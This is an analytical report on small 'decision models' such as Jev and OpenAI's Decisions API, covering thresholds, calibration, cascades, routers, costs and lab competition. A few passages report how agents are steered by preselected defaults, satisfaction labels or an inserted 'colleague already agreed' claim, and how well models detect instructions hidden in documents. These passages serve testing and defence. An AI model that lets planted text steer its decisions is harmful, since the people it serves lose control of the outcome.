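The rule goes back to *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the derivation. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.50, the default in most software.

At the support desk, an unnecessary review and a missed ticket don't cost the same. A review takes two minutes, which costs $1 at $30 an hour. Suppose one missed ticket in ten loses a customer worth $200. A miss then costs $20 on average. Handling the same ticket correctly would still have cost $1 for the review, so the miss costs $19 more. The threshold is therefore 1 / (1 + 19) = 0.05. The software should hold the ticket that has a 0.30 probability of needing a person, even though it probably doesn't need one.

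The threshold can also differ from ticket to ticket. In Elkan's example of card payments, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount. For a customer worth $2,000 instead of $200, the desk's threshold would fall from 5% to 0.5%.

Choosing a team works slightly differently, because the alternative to using the model's answer is having a person sort the ticket. Assume that sorting a ticket takes half a minute and costs 25 cents, and that correcting a wrong choice takes a minute and costs 50 cents. If the top team has a probability of *p*, automatic routing costs 50 × (1 − *p*) cents on average, which is less than 25 cents when *p* is above 0.50. A manager who required 95% confidence would therefore pay 25 cents to have a person sort a ticket at 90% confidence, where the expected cost of a mistake is 5 cents.

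### When the probabilities are wrong

These calculations assume that *p* is the true probability. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) had Jev choose among 77 customer intents. Jev gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right. Of the answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, only 44% were right. The desk's rule would route tickets in that range automatically, although using a person would be slightly cheaper.

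A threshold near 0 or 1 can do much more damage. In *TypedBench*'s phishing test, a threshold of 4.8% flagged almost every legitimate email because Jev was underconfident.

Jev can also be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. In *Beyond Ranking*, Lin (2026) tested Jev on search results and found that only 66% of the passages it scored above 0.9 were relevant. Islam cites an audit of Texas police crash reports in which Jev was underconfident. A correction that suits one task could therefore make calibration worse on another.

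The desk can fix this in two ways. One is to correct the probabilities and then use the formula. In Islam's test, a temperature fitted on 50 labelled messages lowered the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.2 to 5.9 percentage points. Fitting it on 400 lowered the gap only to 5.8, probably because a single number can't correct the remaining error. Lin fitted a two-parameter correction on 2,257 labelled pairs of queries and passages. This correction removed much of the error and still worked on a later collection.

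The other way is to search for the threshold that gives the lowest total penalty on labelled examples. Ling and Sheng point out that this requires only a good ranking, in which riskier tickets score higher than safer ones. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, does this for loan applications. The penalty for approving a bad loan is five times that for refusing a good one, so the formula gives a threshold of 1/6, or about 0.17. The search gave 0.02. On new applications, that threshold reduced the total penalty to 134, from 232 with the default threshold. The large difference between 0.17 and 0.02 suggests that the classifier's probabilities were far too extreme.

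Searching for a threshold is simpler, but the desk has to repeat the search whenever the costs change. With corrected probabilities, the desk only has to recalculate the threshold from the formula, and it can use a different one for each customer.

Both methods need labels, and OpenAI's guide to the Decisions API recommends taking them from the developer's own application. *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai* (Levin, 2026) advises checking that a stored answer is correct and answers the same question as the model. For instance, the support desk's records might show that a person opened a ticket, but that doesn't mean a person had to see it before anything happened.

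For 6.2% of Islam's messages, Jev gave the correct intent a probability of exactly zero, so no threshold could recover it.

### Six decision models on 100 conversations

Many developers keep the default threshold of 0.50. Husain and Saha tested how much this hurts performance, using 100 logs of conversations and actions from an apartment-leasing agent. People had already marked each log as a pass or a failure. Failures included botched bookings and cases the agent should have handed to a person. Six decision models then estimated the probability that each log contained a failure.

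The default threshold of 0.50 can miss every failure even when a model ranks all the failures above the good logs. If every failure scored 0.40 and every good log scored 0.10, a threshold of 0.30 would separate them without error, but a threshold of 0.50 would flag none of the failures.

Real scores overlap, so a lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. Husain and Saha looked for thresholds at which at least 80% of the flagged logs were real failures (precision) and the model caught at least 80% of all failures (recall):

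| Model | Reached 80% precision and 80% recall |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Decisions API | Yes |
| Perplexity Decider | Yes |
| Liquid d1-ultra | Yes |
| Liquid d1 | No |
| Cloudflare Clef Flash | No |
| Jev 1.13 | No |

The Decisions API separated failures from good logs best, although it was less accurate than Jev in System1-Arena. A general ranking is therefore a poor guide to performance on a single task. Tuning the thresholds to maximise F1 improved d1 and Clef Flash more than the three models that met both minimums. A better threshold can therefore make up for only part of a model's weakness.

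Results from only 100 logs are enough to make a shortlist but not to choose a winner. If half the logs contained failures and a model caught 40 of the 50, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. If only 20 logs contained failures and the model caught the same 80%, the range would be 58% to 92%. So a model that just missed the 80% mark could easily be better than one that just reached it.

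Choosing the threshold and measuring its performance on the same logs also makes the result look too good. Husain and Saha recommend five-fold cross-validation, which means dividing the logs into five groups, choosing a threshold on four and testing it on the fifth, then repeating this until every group has been the test group. That removes the bias, but each test group still has only 20 logs.

### Jev and Laya on an agent's small decisions

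An agent's harness, the code that connects its language model to tools and data, has to make many kinds of decision, and a model can be good at some and useless at others. Li compared Jev with the much smaller open model Laya on 11 of them. The test has 7,283 cases from 18 public sources, plus 6,640 variants, and both models received identical inputs. Jev was more accurate on nine kinds of decision, by 11 to 46 percentage points, and the models tied on the other two. Some of the accuracy figures, in percent, were:

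| Decision | Jev | Laya |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 2 to 50 tools to use, with unrelated alternatives | 99.5 | 84.0 |
| The same with similar alternatives, where only one tool is valid | 98.9 | 61.6 |
| Which of at least 60 intents a message expresses | 81.0 | 35.0 |
| Whether a request needs a tool at all | 78.7 | 59.3 |
| Whether the evidence supports an answer | 90.0 | 79.0 |
| Whether a passage helps to answer a question | 61.0 | 60.5 |

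With unrelated alternatives, Laya chose the right tool every time from a list of two, but only 54% of the time from a list of 50. Jev's accuracy never fell below 98.8%. With similar alternatives, Laya's accuracy on lists of 50 was 31%, partly because it severely shortens long lists of options.

Jev also seemed to do worse when choosing between similar tools, at 84.5%, until Li had another language model check the questions. In about a fifth of them, a second tool would have worked just as well, so Jev lost points for reasonable choices. The figures in the table exclude these ambiguous questions.

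Both models were much better at choosing a tool than at identifying requests that needed none. For those requests, Jev still chose a tool 40% of the time and Laya 75%. An agent built on either model should have an explicit "no tool" option, which its developer should test separately.

Reversing the list of options changed 30.3% of Laya's answers but only 1.8% of Jev's. When the list had 60 to 77 labels, more than half of Laya's answers changed.

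Rewording the instructions affected both models. Across four wordings and two samples of cases, accuracy varied by 5 to 15 points on each kind of decision. The first version of the study tried only one alternative wording and estimated the variation at about 2 points. On the four tasks where Jev had a clear advantage, it led with every combination of wording and sample. But a three-point difference between two models tested with a single prompt is weak evidence that one is better.

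Jev was good at detecting instructions hidden in documents, but Laya missed many. Li advises against using either model as the only safety check or relying on either to detect personal data.

Jev and Laya both failed most clearly at model routing, which means deciding whether a request needs an expensive language model or a cheap one can handle it. Half of the test requests needed the expensive model, but Jev chose the cheap one 99.5% of the time, so it was right half the time. Laya did no better than chance either. This is unsurprising because the request alone gives little information about what another model can do. The labels were also noisy, since most came from multiple-choice questions that the cheap model could sometimes answer by guessing.

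### Thresholds on new cases

If the desk wants to miss no more than 5% of the tickets that need a person, it can always find a threshold that meets this target on its labelled tickets. To test thresholds on cases not used to choose them, Li chose a threshold on one random half of the cases, measured the misses on the other half, and repeated this 500 times for each kind of decision.

The typical miss rate was close to the 5% target, but about half of the splits exceeded it. In the worst 5% of splits, the miss rate was at least 6% to 8% for the decision with 800 positive cases (cases the software should catch), and at least 10% to 17% for the decisions with 100 to 200. With 100 positive cases, the threshold for a 5% target depends on the scores of the five lowest-scoring ones, so a few unusual tickets can move it a long way.

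The desk therefore needs several hundred positive cases or a safety margin. For example, if it can't accept more than 5% in use, it could aim for 3% on its labelled tickets.

### When a gate saves money

A gate is a cheap decision that determines whether a more expensive step runs. Let *c*_gate be the cost of running the gate on one request, *a* the share of expensive calls it avoids, and *c*_call the cost of one such call. Without the gate, each request costs *c*_call. With it, each costs

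*c*_gate + (1 − *a*) × *c*_call

so the gate saves money only if

*c*_gate < *a* × *c*_call

Li first overlooked the left side of this condition. Li used Jev to clear harmless requests so that a larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had to review only the rest. With a threshold of 0.1, Jev cleared 34.4% of the requests. The first version of the study reported a saving of 23.9%, but this left out the cost of Jev's own tokens. With that cost included, the saving was 4.3%.

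The reviewer cost $72 per million requests, and Jev about $14. Avoiding a third of the reviews saved only $17, or about $3 after subtracting Jev's cost. The avoided reviews cost less than average, probably because the requests were shorter. At a stricter threshold of 0.05, Jev cleared fewer requests and the whole system cost 4.7% more than the reviewer alone. A threshold of 0.3 cut the cost by 19%, but the system missed more harmful requests.

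The result is very different with a more expensive reviewer. The table applies the same 23.9% reduction to the costs per million requests in System1-Arena. These figures are only illustrative because System1-Arena used different requests.

| Reviewer | Cost without gate | Saved on reviews | Cost of gate | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $72 | $17 | $14 | $3 (4%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | $143 | $34 | $14 | $20 (14%) |
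| GPT-6 Sol | $2,833 | $677 | $14 | $663 (23%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $10,380 | $2,481 | $14 | $2,467 (24%) |

At the support desk, Jev costs $44 a month and GPT-6 Luna with a JSON reply costs $117, so Jev placed in front of Luna would have to avoid 38% of the calls to Luna to cover its own cost. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2,330 a month, so Jev would have to avoid only 2% of the calls to Sol.

A gate's mistakes also cost money. Li repeatedly split the data in half, chose the thresholds on one half and tested them on the other. Adding Jev caused at least one additional miss in 47% of the splits. If wrongly clearing a request costs more than $3, one such mistake in a million requests cancels the whole saving from putting the gate in front of the cheap reviewer.

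Speed may be a better reason to use this gate. Jev cleared a request in about 0.3 seconds, while a typical batch of reviews took 4.1 seconds. But requests that Jev doesn't clear have to wait for both models, so the gate makes them slower.

The possible saving also depends on how many calls are unnecessary. Li used Jev and Laya to check whether a retrieved passage was relevant before a larger model wrote an answer. Even a perfect check could have avoided only 58% of the calls, because the other passages were relevant. With a limit of 5% on wrongly rejected passages, Jev avoided 20% of the calls and Laya 8%. In a more realistic test with five passages at a time, both models detected fewer than 40% of the cases where none of the passages contained the answer. Li suggests searching again when the relevance score is low, instead of skipping the answer.

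### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

In a cascade, a fast model answers every question, and a larger model takes over only when the fast model's confidence is below a threshold. If the fast model costs *c*_1 per question, the larger one *c*_2, and the fast model passes on a share *e* of the questions, the cascade is cheaper than the larger model alone when

*e* < 1 − *c*_1 / *c*_2

*CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, gives this condition. It is the same as the gate condition, with 1 − *e* as the share of calls avoided.

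*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* describes one cascade that saved money and one that didn't. In the first, a small decision model called this-that-model-1.0 passed 30% of its questions about customers' intents to Gemma-4-31B. The cascade matched Gemma's accuracy of 94.2% at 37% of its cost. In the second, Kev-9B passed 56% of its decisions to a hosted model, and the cascade cost 8% more than the hosted model alone and was no more accurate. These figures imply that Kev cost about half as much per decision as the hosted model, so it would have had to keep more than half of the decisions to save money.

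The savings also depend on whether the fast model is less confident on the cases it gets wrong. According to Roitman, poor calibration makes a cascade either send too many easy cases to the larger model or keep hard ones that the fast model gets wrong, and the second problem is harder to notice. Li tried a cascade in which Laya answered whenever its confidence was at least 0.9 and Jev answered the rest. Accuracy fell from Jev's 76.7% to 70.7%, because about a quarter of Laya's confident answers were wrong. Per million decisions, the cascade saved $16 and made 60,000 more errors.

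A cascade can also be more accurate than either of its models if they make different mistakes. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) tested this on texts in Indonesian regional languages. Jev scored a macro-F1 of 0.629 at identifying emotions, and IndoBERT, a trained encoder, scored 0.647. Sending IndoBERT the 30% of decisions where Jev's confidence was lowest raised the score to 0.676. A team that already has such an encoder pays extra for this gain because it has to call Jev for every text. With DeepSeek as the larger model, the cascade matched DeepSeek's accuracy and cut the API cost by 24% to 77%.

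For the support desk, the cost of staff time matters more than the cost of either model. In Islam's test, 58% to 60% of the messages could be handled without a person if the automatic answers had to be right 95% of the time. If the desk applied that standard to its million tickets, about 400,000 would go to staff, and sorting them at 25 cents each would cost $100,000 a month. Sending the same tickets to GPT-6.2 Sol would cost $932. When the small model is uncertain, the desk should try the larger model next and ask a person only if that model is uncertain too. The desk's five teams are easier to tell apart than the test's 77 intents, so fewer tickets would probably need to go beyond the small model.

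The desk might not need Jev in that case. The cascade of Jev and Sol would cost $976 a month, $1,354 less than using Sol for every ticket. At 50 cents per mistake, that saving would cover about 2,700 corrections. The cascade would lose money if it misrouted an additional 0.3% of tickets compared with Sol alone.

### Choosing a model before the call

A cascade runs the fast model even when it doesn't use the answer. A router avoids this by choosing which model should answer before running any of them. Jev and Laya couldn't do this from a description alone, but a small classifier can learn it from records of which models succeeded on which requests.

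In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) built such a router for tool calls. They ran about 99,000 requests through eight general models and checked whether each model called the right functions with the right arguments. They then trained DistilBERT to predict which of the eight would succeed on a new request. Platt scaling, fitted separately for each model, turns these predictions into calibrated probabilities. The router picks the model with the lowest average cost among those whose probability exceeds a threshold. If it predicts that every model will fail, it abstains and returns the request to the agent, which can ask the user for more information.

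The threshold made a large difference:

| Method | Correct tool calls (%) | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini for every request | 72.3 | $1,280 |
| GPT-5.3-chat for every request | 75.6 | $6,620 |
| Router, uncorrected scores, threshold 0.5 | 73.3 | $1,160 |
| Router, calibrated, tuned threshold of 0.85 | 77.9 | $2,560 |
| The same with abstention, threshold 0.90 | 78.3 | $2,750 |

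With the default threshold, the router was less accurate than GPT-5.3-chat, the best single model. With calibrated probabilities and a tuned threshold, it was more accurate and cost less than half as much. The final version abstained on 9% of requests and caught 57% of the requests that no model could answer.

A combination of models can beat each model used alone because the models fail on different requests, and a higher price doesn't guarantee a better result. GPT-5.4 cost 71% more per request than GPT-5.3-chat but was slightly less accurate. Qwen-3.5-9B had the same input price as GPT-5-nano and a lower output price, yet cost more per request because it used more tokens.

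The gate condition is easy to meet here. Running DistilBERT costs at most $1.57 per million requests, and 99% of its decisions take less than 17 ms. Labelling the training requests cost about $2,300, which the router recovers after 600,000 requests if the alternative is GPT-5.3-chat.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the router on Glaive, a collection of requests they had left out of training. It was slightly more accurate than the best single model and cost about a seventh as much. But every model could answer 74% of these requests, and a simple method that looked up the ten most similar training requests did as well as the router. The router also detected only 2.8% of the requests that no model could answer. Another company would need new labelled examples to set the router's abstention threshold before using it.

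Newer models weaken the financial case for the router. In a separate comparison, GPT-6 Luna was 4.5 points less accurate than the router, which cost 6.6 times as much. Each additional correct tool call from the router therefore costs roughly 5 cents. That may be worth it when an agent places orders or moves money, but perhaps not when it looks up the weather. Adding Luna to the list of models would probably make the router cheaper, but Agarwal and colleagues would have to retrain it.

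### Steering a decision with a default or a label

Any text that a decision model reads can move its probabilities across a threshold, including text from people who want a particular answer. Kaltenpoth and colleagues built a simulated grocery shop in which agents almost always kept a preselected product. They also tested a label saying that one of the two products had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Each model made 200 shopping trips per condition, with the products in random order and the label on each product equally often.

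| Model | No label or default (%) | Satisfaction label (%) | Preselected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 47–49 | 82 | 99.9 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 47–49 | 75 | 97.5 |
| Liquid d1 | 47–49 | 96 | 99.4 |

The figures are the share of choices in which the agent bought the target product. All three models responded more strongly to the default than to the label. In an earlier version of the experiment, general models with high reasoning responded more strongly to the label, following it in 98% of cases and keeping the default in 86%. Kaltenpoth and colleagues connect this with the psychological theory that defaults work on automatic judgement. But they used slightly different instructions and software in the two experiments, and tested only one example of each kind of influence.

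As with the default, following the label wasn't necessarily a mistake. A harder test would give the models a reason to ignore the label, such as a much lower price for the other product.

The desk can test its own questions in a similar way by adding "your colleague already agreed that this is urgent" to 100 ordinary tickets and counting how many cross the threshold for urgent treatment. If many do, the software should check such claims against the account history before acting on them.

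### A test before deployment

The desk can test a fast model in four steps:

1. **Label its own tickets.** If 3% of tickets need a person, a random sample of 500 contains only about 15 of them, and finding 300 takes around 10,000 tickets. Past cases can supply more, but the desk should then adjust for the fact that they are rarer in normal traffic.
2. **Change the order and the wording.** Run the same tickets with the options reversed and with three or four versions of each question. If many answers change, rewrite the question or try another model.
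3. **Choose the threshold on one half and test it on the other.** Repeat this with different random halves. If the miss rate often exceeds the limit, choose a more cautious threshold or label more tickets.
4. **Add up the cost of the whole system.** Include the fast model's tokens, calls to the larger model, staff time and corrections. Compare the total with the cost of using either model alone.

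## What this means for competition between AI labs

A customer that has tested one decision model on its own tickets can run the same test on competing models, and many were available by late October 2026.

TypeSafe opened early access to Jev on 15 September, according to *The fastest-adopted model on Vercel this year cannot write a word* (Constantin, 2026), although Almeida dated the announcement a day earlier. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced its Decisions API at DevDay, and *OpenAI 推出 Decisions API，与 Jev 正面竞争* (杨, 2026) described it as competing head-on with Jev. Microsoft released Microsoft-Decision-1 on 9 October, according to *微软推出 Microsoft-Decision-1 决策模型，基于 Qwen3.5-9B* (杨, 2026), and announced version 1.1 in November (Microsoft, 2026).

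| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after Jev's launch |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September | TypeSafe opens early access to Jev | 0 |
| 29 September | OpenAI announces the Decisions API | 14 |
| 6 October | OpenAI releases a public beta | 21 |
| 9 October | Microsoft releases Microsoft-Decision-1 | 24 |
| By 20 October | Liquid d1, Perplexity Decider and Cloudflare Clef are on the market | 35 or fewer |
| 22 October | OpenAI makes the Decisions API generally available | 37 |
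| 18 November | Microsoft announces Microsoft-Decision-1.1 | 64 |

The entry for 20 October comes from Saha's list of decision models. Amazon Web Services is also involved through Strands Decider 2B, part of its open-source agent toolkit, Strands.

Anthropic and Google had no entry on Saha's list. Google competes indirectly, because anyone can download Gemma-4-31B and read answers from it. Anthropic may have less reason to hurry, because a cheap decision service could replace calls that earn it far more. In System1-Arena, Claude Opus 5.5 cost over 90 times as much per request as the Decisions API. This motive is a guess, and Anthropic could equally be preparing its own service.

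### OpenAI's advantages

Shao (2026) points out in *Jev, an AI for making quick decisions, has been a viral hit* that the Decisions API uses a model OpenAI already had. OpenAI didn't have to pretrain anything for it, and can presumably move servers between text and decisions as demand changes. A company that sells only decisions has nothing else to run on its GPUs when demand is low.

Fourteen days is very little time to design and test a service, so OpenAI probably either started before Jev came out or had very little to build. If it had very little to build, any lab with a cheap general model could do the same.

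OpenAI also has the advantage of existing customers. A bank that has already approved OpenAI as a supplier may not need another security review to start using the Decisions API. OpenAI offers data processing in the US and the EU, which some of these customers require.

Some general models were competitive on price even before OpenAI responded. In mid-September, Jevals compared Jev with six general models. They cost between $0.023 and $1.50 per 1,000 decisions, and Jev cost between $0.029 and $0.043. The fastest general model had a median latency of 0.53 seconds, against 0.44 to 0.48 for Jev. The lowest figures may come from different sets of questions. *Jev creator TypeSafe closes $870M round at $7.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) relays that Jev is up to 200 times faster and 100 times more cost-efficient than some leading models, but a customer choosing Jev over a lab's cheapest model would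 gain much less.

The Decisions API responded quickly but less accurately, scoring below both GPT-6 Luna and the cheaper Jev in System1-Arena. If refusals caused most of the gap, OpenAI could close it by changing how the service handles offensive text, without a new model. The support desk might not notice the gap anyway, because the Decisions API and Jev scored about the same on routing questions.

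### A small model close to a lab's cheap one

In System1-Arena, Microsoft-Decision-1 was almost as accurate as Luna at about a quarter of the cost. So a company can download a free model, train it further and compete with a leading lab's cheap general model.

That is good evidence for specialised models but weaker evidence for specialist companies, because Microsoft is one of the world's largest software companies and also develops general models.

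Peter Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA had argued for small models a year earlier, in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They define a small model as one that can run on ordinary consumer hardware fast enough for a single user, which at the time meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They argue that agents mostly use language models for narrow, repetitive tasks, and that a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They estimate that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the large-model calls in three open-source agents. They based these estimates on their judgement of what the agents do, and didn't replace the models and measure the results.

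They also discuss the objection that a larger model understands language better, which helps even on a narrow task. Claude Opus 5.5's lead in System1-Arena partly supports this. The second objection is that a central provider can run a large model cheaply by keeping its GPUs busy. This applies to a support desk that rents a GPU for its own small model, but not to Jev, because TypeSafe also pools requests from many customers.

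NVIDIA could gain or lose from a shift to small models. They need less computing per call, which is bad for GPU sales. But if thousands of companies ran their own small models, they would need a lot of hardware that sat idle for much of the day.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a 2026 paper by Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues, makes a broader case for specialisation. They argue that humans aren't truly general, so researchers should aim for systems that can learn to exceed humans at any important task, rather than for a machine that can do everything a human can. LeCun would benefit if investors agreed, because he founded AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to large language models.

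The argument applies only loosely to decision models. Jev produces narrow output but answers questions on any subject, which is its main advantage over a trained classifier. In Microsoft's case, general pretraining also accounted for most of Qwen's accuracy, since post-training added only about six points.

### How easily others can follow

If Microsoft can turn a free model into a good decision model, so can many other companies. 杨 reported that Quyet-1.0-Large was the second-fastest model in Microsoft's own tests. Three days later, Smith named H2O-Lightning-4B as the runner-up. Microsoft may have updated its comparison, or the two reports may use different measures. Microsoft had at least two lesser-known rivals within a month of Jev's launch.

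Doing it well is harder. Microsoft reported that its model had the highest accuracy across 36 benchmarks with nearly 150,000 questions, but Chen and colleagues found both Jev and Decision-2.0-Vega-27B more accurate than Microsoft's model. Jev was also far better than the open model Kev-9B at applying *TypedBench*'s written rule to tickets. TypeSafe apparently knows something about training that its imitators don't, at least for rules of that kind.

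Many of those imitators depend on Alibaba. Microsoft-Decision-1, Vega, Kev-9B and CLM-8B all start from its Qwen models. Alibaba can't take back weights that people have downloaded, and the Apache 2.0 licence on Qwen3.8-27B allows commercial use. But if Alibaba stopped publishing new versions, decision models built on Qwen would probably fall behind gradually. Some customers may also object to a model of Chinese origin, wherever it runs.

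Labs can build on other models, such as Gemma, and Microsoft already plans to move Decision-1 off Qwen. If Decision-1 stays as accurate after the move, that will be good evidence that the training matters more than the base model.

A rival could also try to train its own model on Jev's answers. At the costs per request in System1-Arena, labelling as many decisions as Geuter and colleagues used to train Gemma would cost about $14 with Jev and $2,700 with Claude Opus 5.5. Jev would also return a probability for every option, which gives the rival's model more information to learn from than a single label does.

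Cost is therefore no obstacle to distillation, but the labs' terms against developing competing models may be. Those terms would be hard to enforce, because a customer labelling 250,000 training examples looks much like one sorting that many tickets. Developers can also avoid the terms by using an open model to label the examples.

### Easy switching and thin margins

OpenAI's question types match Jev's so closely that switching between them takes little work. In *Release: llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, Willison (2026) describes having GPT-6 Astra read OpenAI's documentation and write a plugin modelled on his earlier one for Jev. He published it the day the beta came out.

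Shared formats, such as the common interface for open decision models in llama.cpp and Ollama, make switching easier still. Cloudflare's Clef also takes requests much like Jev's. Vercel, which hosts web applications, has a toolkit for calling models in which Jev's "noul" question is called a "boolean". Developers who use that toolkit learn Vercel's terms, so inventing its own terms gives TypeSafe little protection.

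Five days after Jev's launch, 虎嗅网's *刷屏全球的AI 新顶流Jev，一句话都不说，到底怎么玩？* (2026) reported that Vercel had also switched suppliers, replacing an OpenAI classifier with Jev and finding it more accurate and 5 to 18 times faster. Customers who can switch this quickly can also leave Jev for another supplier.

Testing a new model takes longer than changing the code, because the desk has to choose new thresholds. Suppose the testing takes a developer ten hours at $100 an hour, for a total of $1,000. Moving from the Decisions API to Jev would save the desk $60 a month, so it would take 17 months to recover that cost. A company with a thousand times as many tickets would recover it in about half a day. The customers who bring in the most revenue therefore have the strongest reason to switch.

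Open weights also limit what a vendor can charge. At October's rental rates and 90% utilisation, running Qwen3.5-9B costs about $30 per million requests, and Microsoft charged $38 in System1-Arena for a model of the same size. At that price, a vendor renting GPUs would have about $8 left for staff, research and profit. Microsoft's costs are probably lower, since it runs its own data centres.

Microsoft charges the same price per token as TypeSafe. Almeida concedes that TypeSafe can't prove its price isn't subsidised, and expects the price to fall. If Microsoft or OpenAI sold decisions at a loss, their other businesses could cover the losses for much longer than TypeSafe's investors could.

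But customers may not choose on price, because a mistake costs them far more than a decision does. For the support desk, routing one more ticket in every hundred correctly is worth over a hundred times what it pays for Jev. A vendor whose accuracy stayed one percentage point ahead could charge many times the current price and still leave the customer better off. This also helps large general models, since GPT-6.2 Sol would be worth its much higher price if it routed an additional 0.5% of tickets correctly.

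Profit margins are likely to disappear only where several models are about equally good at the customer's task. That may already be true of sorting tickets into five clearly described teams, but it probably isn't true of applying a complicated policy.

### What could keep a customer from leaving

Records of which answers turned out to be right would help a vendor improve its model. For now, customers hold most of these records and can use them with any model they buy. According to Constantin, TypeSafe trains Jev entirely on synthetic data it generates itself, so customers' corrections don't yet seem to give it an advantage. A vendor might gain an advantage by persuading customers to share their records, although companies are often reluctant to hand over support tickets.

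Reliability is harder to judge from outside, but customers pay for it. A company that has tuned its thresholds wants the same model to be available next month and wants notice before it changes. TypeSafe had to rely on Modal Labs, which runs AI models for others, to handle demand after the launch. That worked, but large customers will probably want a longer record of reliable service.

The established companies have a clear lead in distribution. Microsoft sells Decision-1 through Foundry, its platform for business AI, and through OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models. TypeSafe reached developers through Vercel's AI Gateway, a similar service. Nearly 13% of Vercel's paid teams tried Jev within a day. Shao reports that this was more than twice as many teams as for any previous launch. However, trying a model takes a few minutes, and the figure doesn't show how many teams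 kept using it. TypeSafe plans to use some of its new funding for features that large organisations need.

Bundling could matter even more. A company that buys a complete agent may never choose a decision model, because the agent's maker has already picked one. OpenAI can build its Decisions API into its own agents and voice products, where the customer sees a single price. A specialist would have to build its own agents or sell to agent makers, who buy in huge volumes and can test several models.

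According to 潘 in *a16z领投，AI决策模型Jev爆火数周即完成8.7亿融资，估值75亿美元*, Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, compares TypeSafe with the AI coding tool Cursor. Cursor grew quickly while the labs were selling their own coding tools, and SpaceX bought it for $60 billion in 2026. Casado has an interest in the comparison, since his firm invested in both companies. The products also differ in that programmers work in Cursor all day and get used to it, whereas only software receives Jev's answers.

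### TypeSafe's funding, usage and revenue

TypeSafe raised money quickly. It announced a $40 million seed round, led by the venture firm DCVC, on the day it released Jev. By late September it was discussing a round of $1 billion or more, according to The Information's *Jev Fervor Leads to Talk of Big Valuation Boost*. On 9 October, it announced that it had raised $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion (TypeSafe AI, *TypeSafe A raises Series AI*, 2026). Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Casado joined TypeSafe's board.

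Microsoft released Decision-1 on the same day. The investors had probably agreed their terms before then, but OpenAI had made its announcement ten days earlier, so they invested knowing that at least one leading lab had entered the market.

The usage figures all come from TypeSafe and are hard to interpret. The company says that about a third of the Fortune 500 "are getting their Jev on", but it won't name them, and the phrase could cover anything from one developer's experiment to a system that handles every customer complaint. According to 潘, citing Bloomberg, the company also says that it processes trillions of tokens a day and makes a profit after operating costs. It had just over 20 employees and didn't disclose its revenue.

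The price list allows a rough estimate. At $0.042 per million tokens, a trillion tokens bring in $42,000. If every customer pays the list price, annual revenue is:

| Tokens per day | Revenue per year | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | $31 million | 245 |
| 5 trillion | $77 million | 98 |
| 49 trillion | $750 million | 10 |

Free trials and discounts would lower these figures, and premium contracts would raise them. TypeSafe would have to process about 49 trillion tokens a day at the current price to bring in a tenth of its valuation each year. At the average request length in System1-Arena, that is about 40 billion requests a day, or five for every person on Earth. The investors are presumably counting on other products too, and TypeSafe has promised more models.

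### Whether cheap decisions reduce spending on large models

Almeida named Jev after William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's total use of coal. Almeida is betting that making decisions cheap will likewise increase demand for them, with software making huge numbers of small judgements that nobody would have paid for before.

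Total spending on decisions stays the same only if their number grows by as much as the price falls. The support desk's bills show how much growth that would take:

| Method before switching | Monthly bill | Growth needed with the Decisions API | Growth needed with Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, JSON reply | $117 | 1.1 times | 2.7 times |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, JSON reply | $2,330 | 22 times | 53 times |
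| GPT-6.2 Sol, reasoning and JSON | $5,330 | 51 times | 121 times |

Cheaper decisions won't bring the desk 22 times as many tickets. The desk could ask more questions about each ticket, but it would have to ask roughly 375 instead of four to spend $2,330 on the Decisions API.

Growth is more likely to come from new uses. Willison has experimented with Jev for search, where a simple method finds 100 likely results and Jev scores each one. If scoring one result takes 300 tokens, a thousand searches cost $1.26 with Jev. With GPT-6.2 Sol, the input alone would cost $60, which few search engines could justify. Almost nobody would have used a large model for this, so Jev isn't taking revenue from one.

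Agents could end up spending more or less on large models. If cheap checks make agents more dependable, companies may give them more work, and a large model will still write the text and code. But each task will need fewer calls to that model. Belcak and colleagues' lowest estimate of the share of calls that could move to a small model was 40%. If 40% of spending moved too, agents would have to do 1.7 times as much work to restore the large model's revenue. If 70% moved, they would have to do 3.3 times as much. The real figures may be lower, since the calls that a small model can handle are probably cheaper than average.

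According to Shao, Almeida expects that the vast majority of requests to AI models will eventually come from code instead of people. This forecast doesn't include an estimate of how many of those requests will have a fixed list of answers. TypeSafe's figure of trillions of tokens doesn't show this either, because it doesn't separate new uses from replaced ones. Vercel's classifier is one known case of replacement.

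OpenAI is exposed to both effects. When a customer moves from Luna's JSON replies to the Decisions API, OpenAI loses about a tenth of the revenue and probably saves some computing. When a customer moves from GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI loses more than 95% of the revenue. But holding back the Decisions API wouldn't have kept that customer, who could have gone to TypeSafe or Microsoft, and OpenAI would then have lost all of the revenue.
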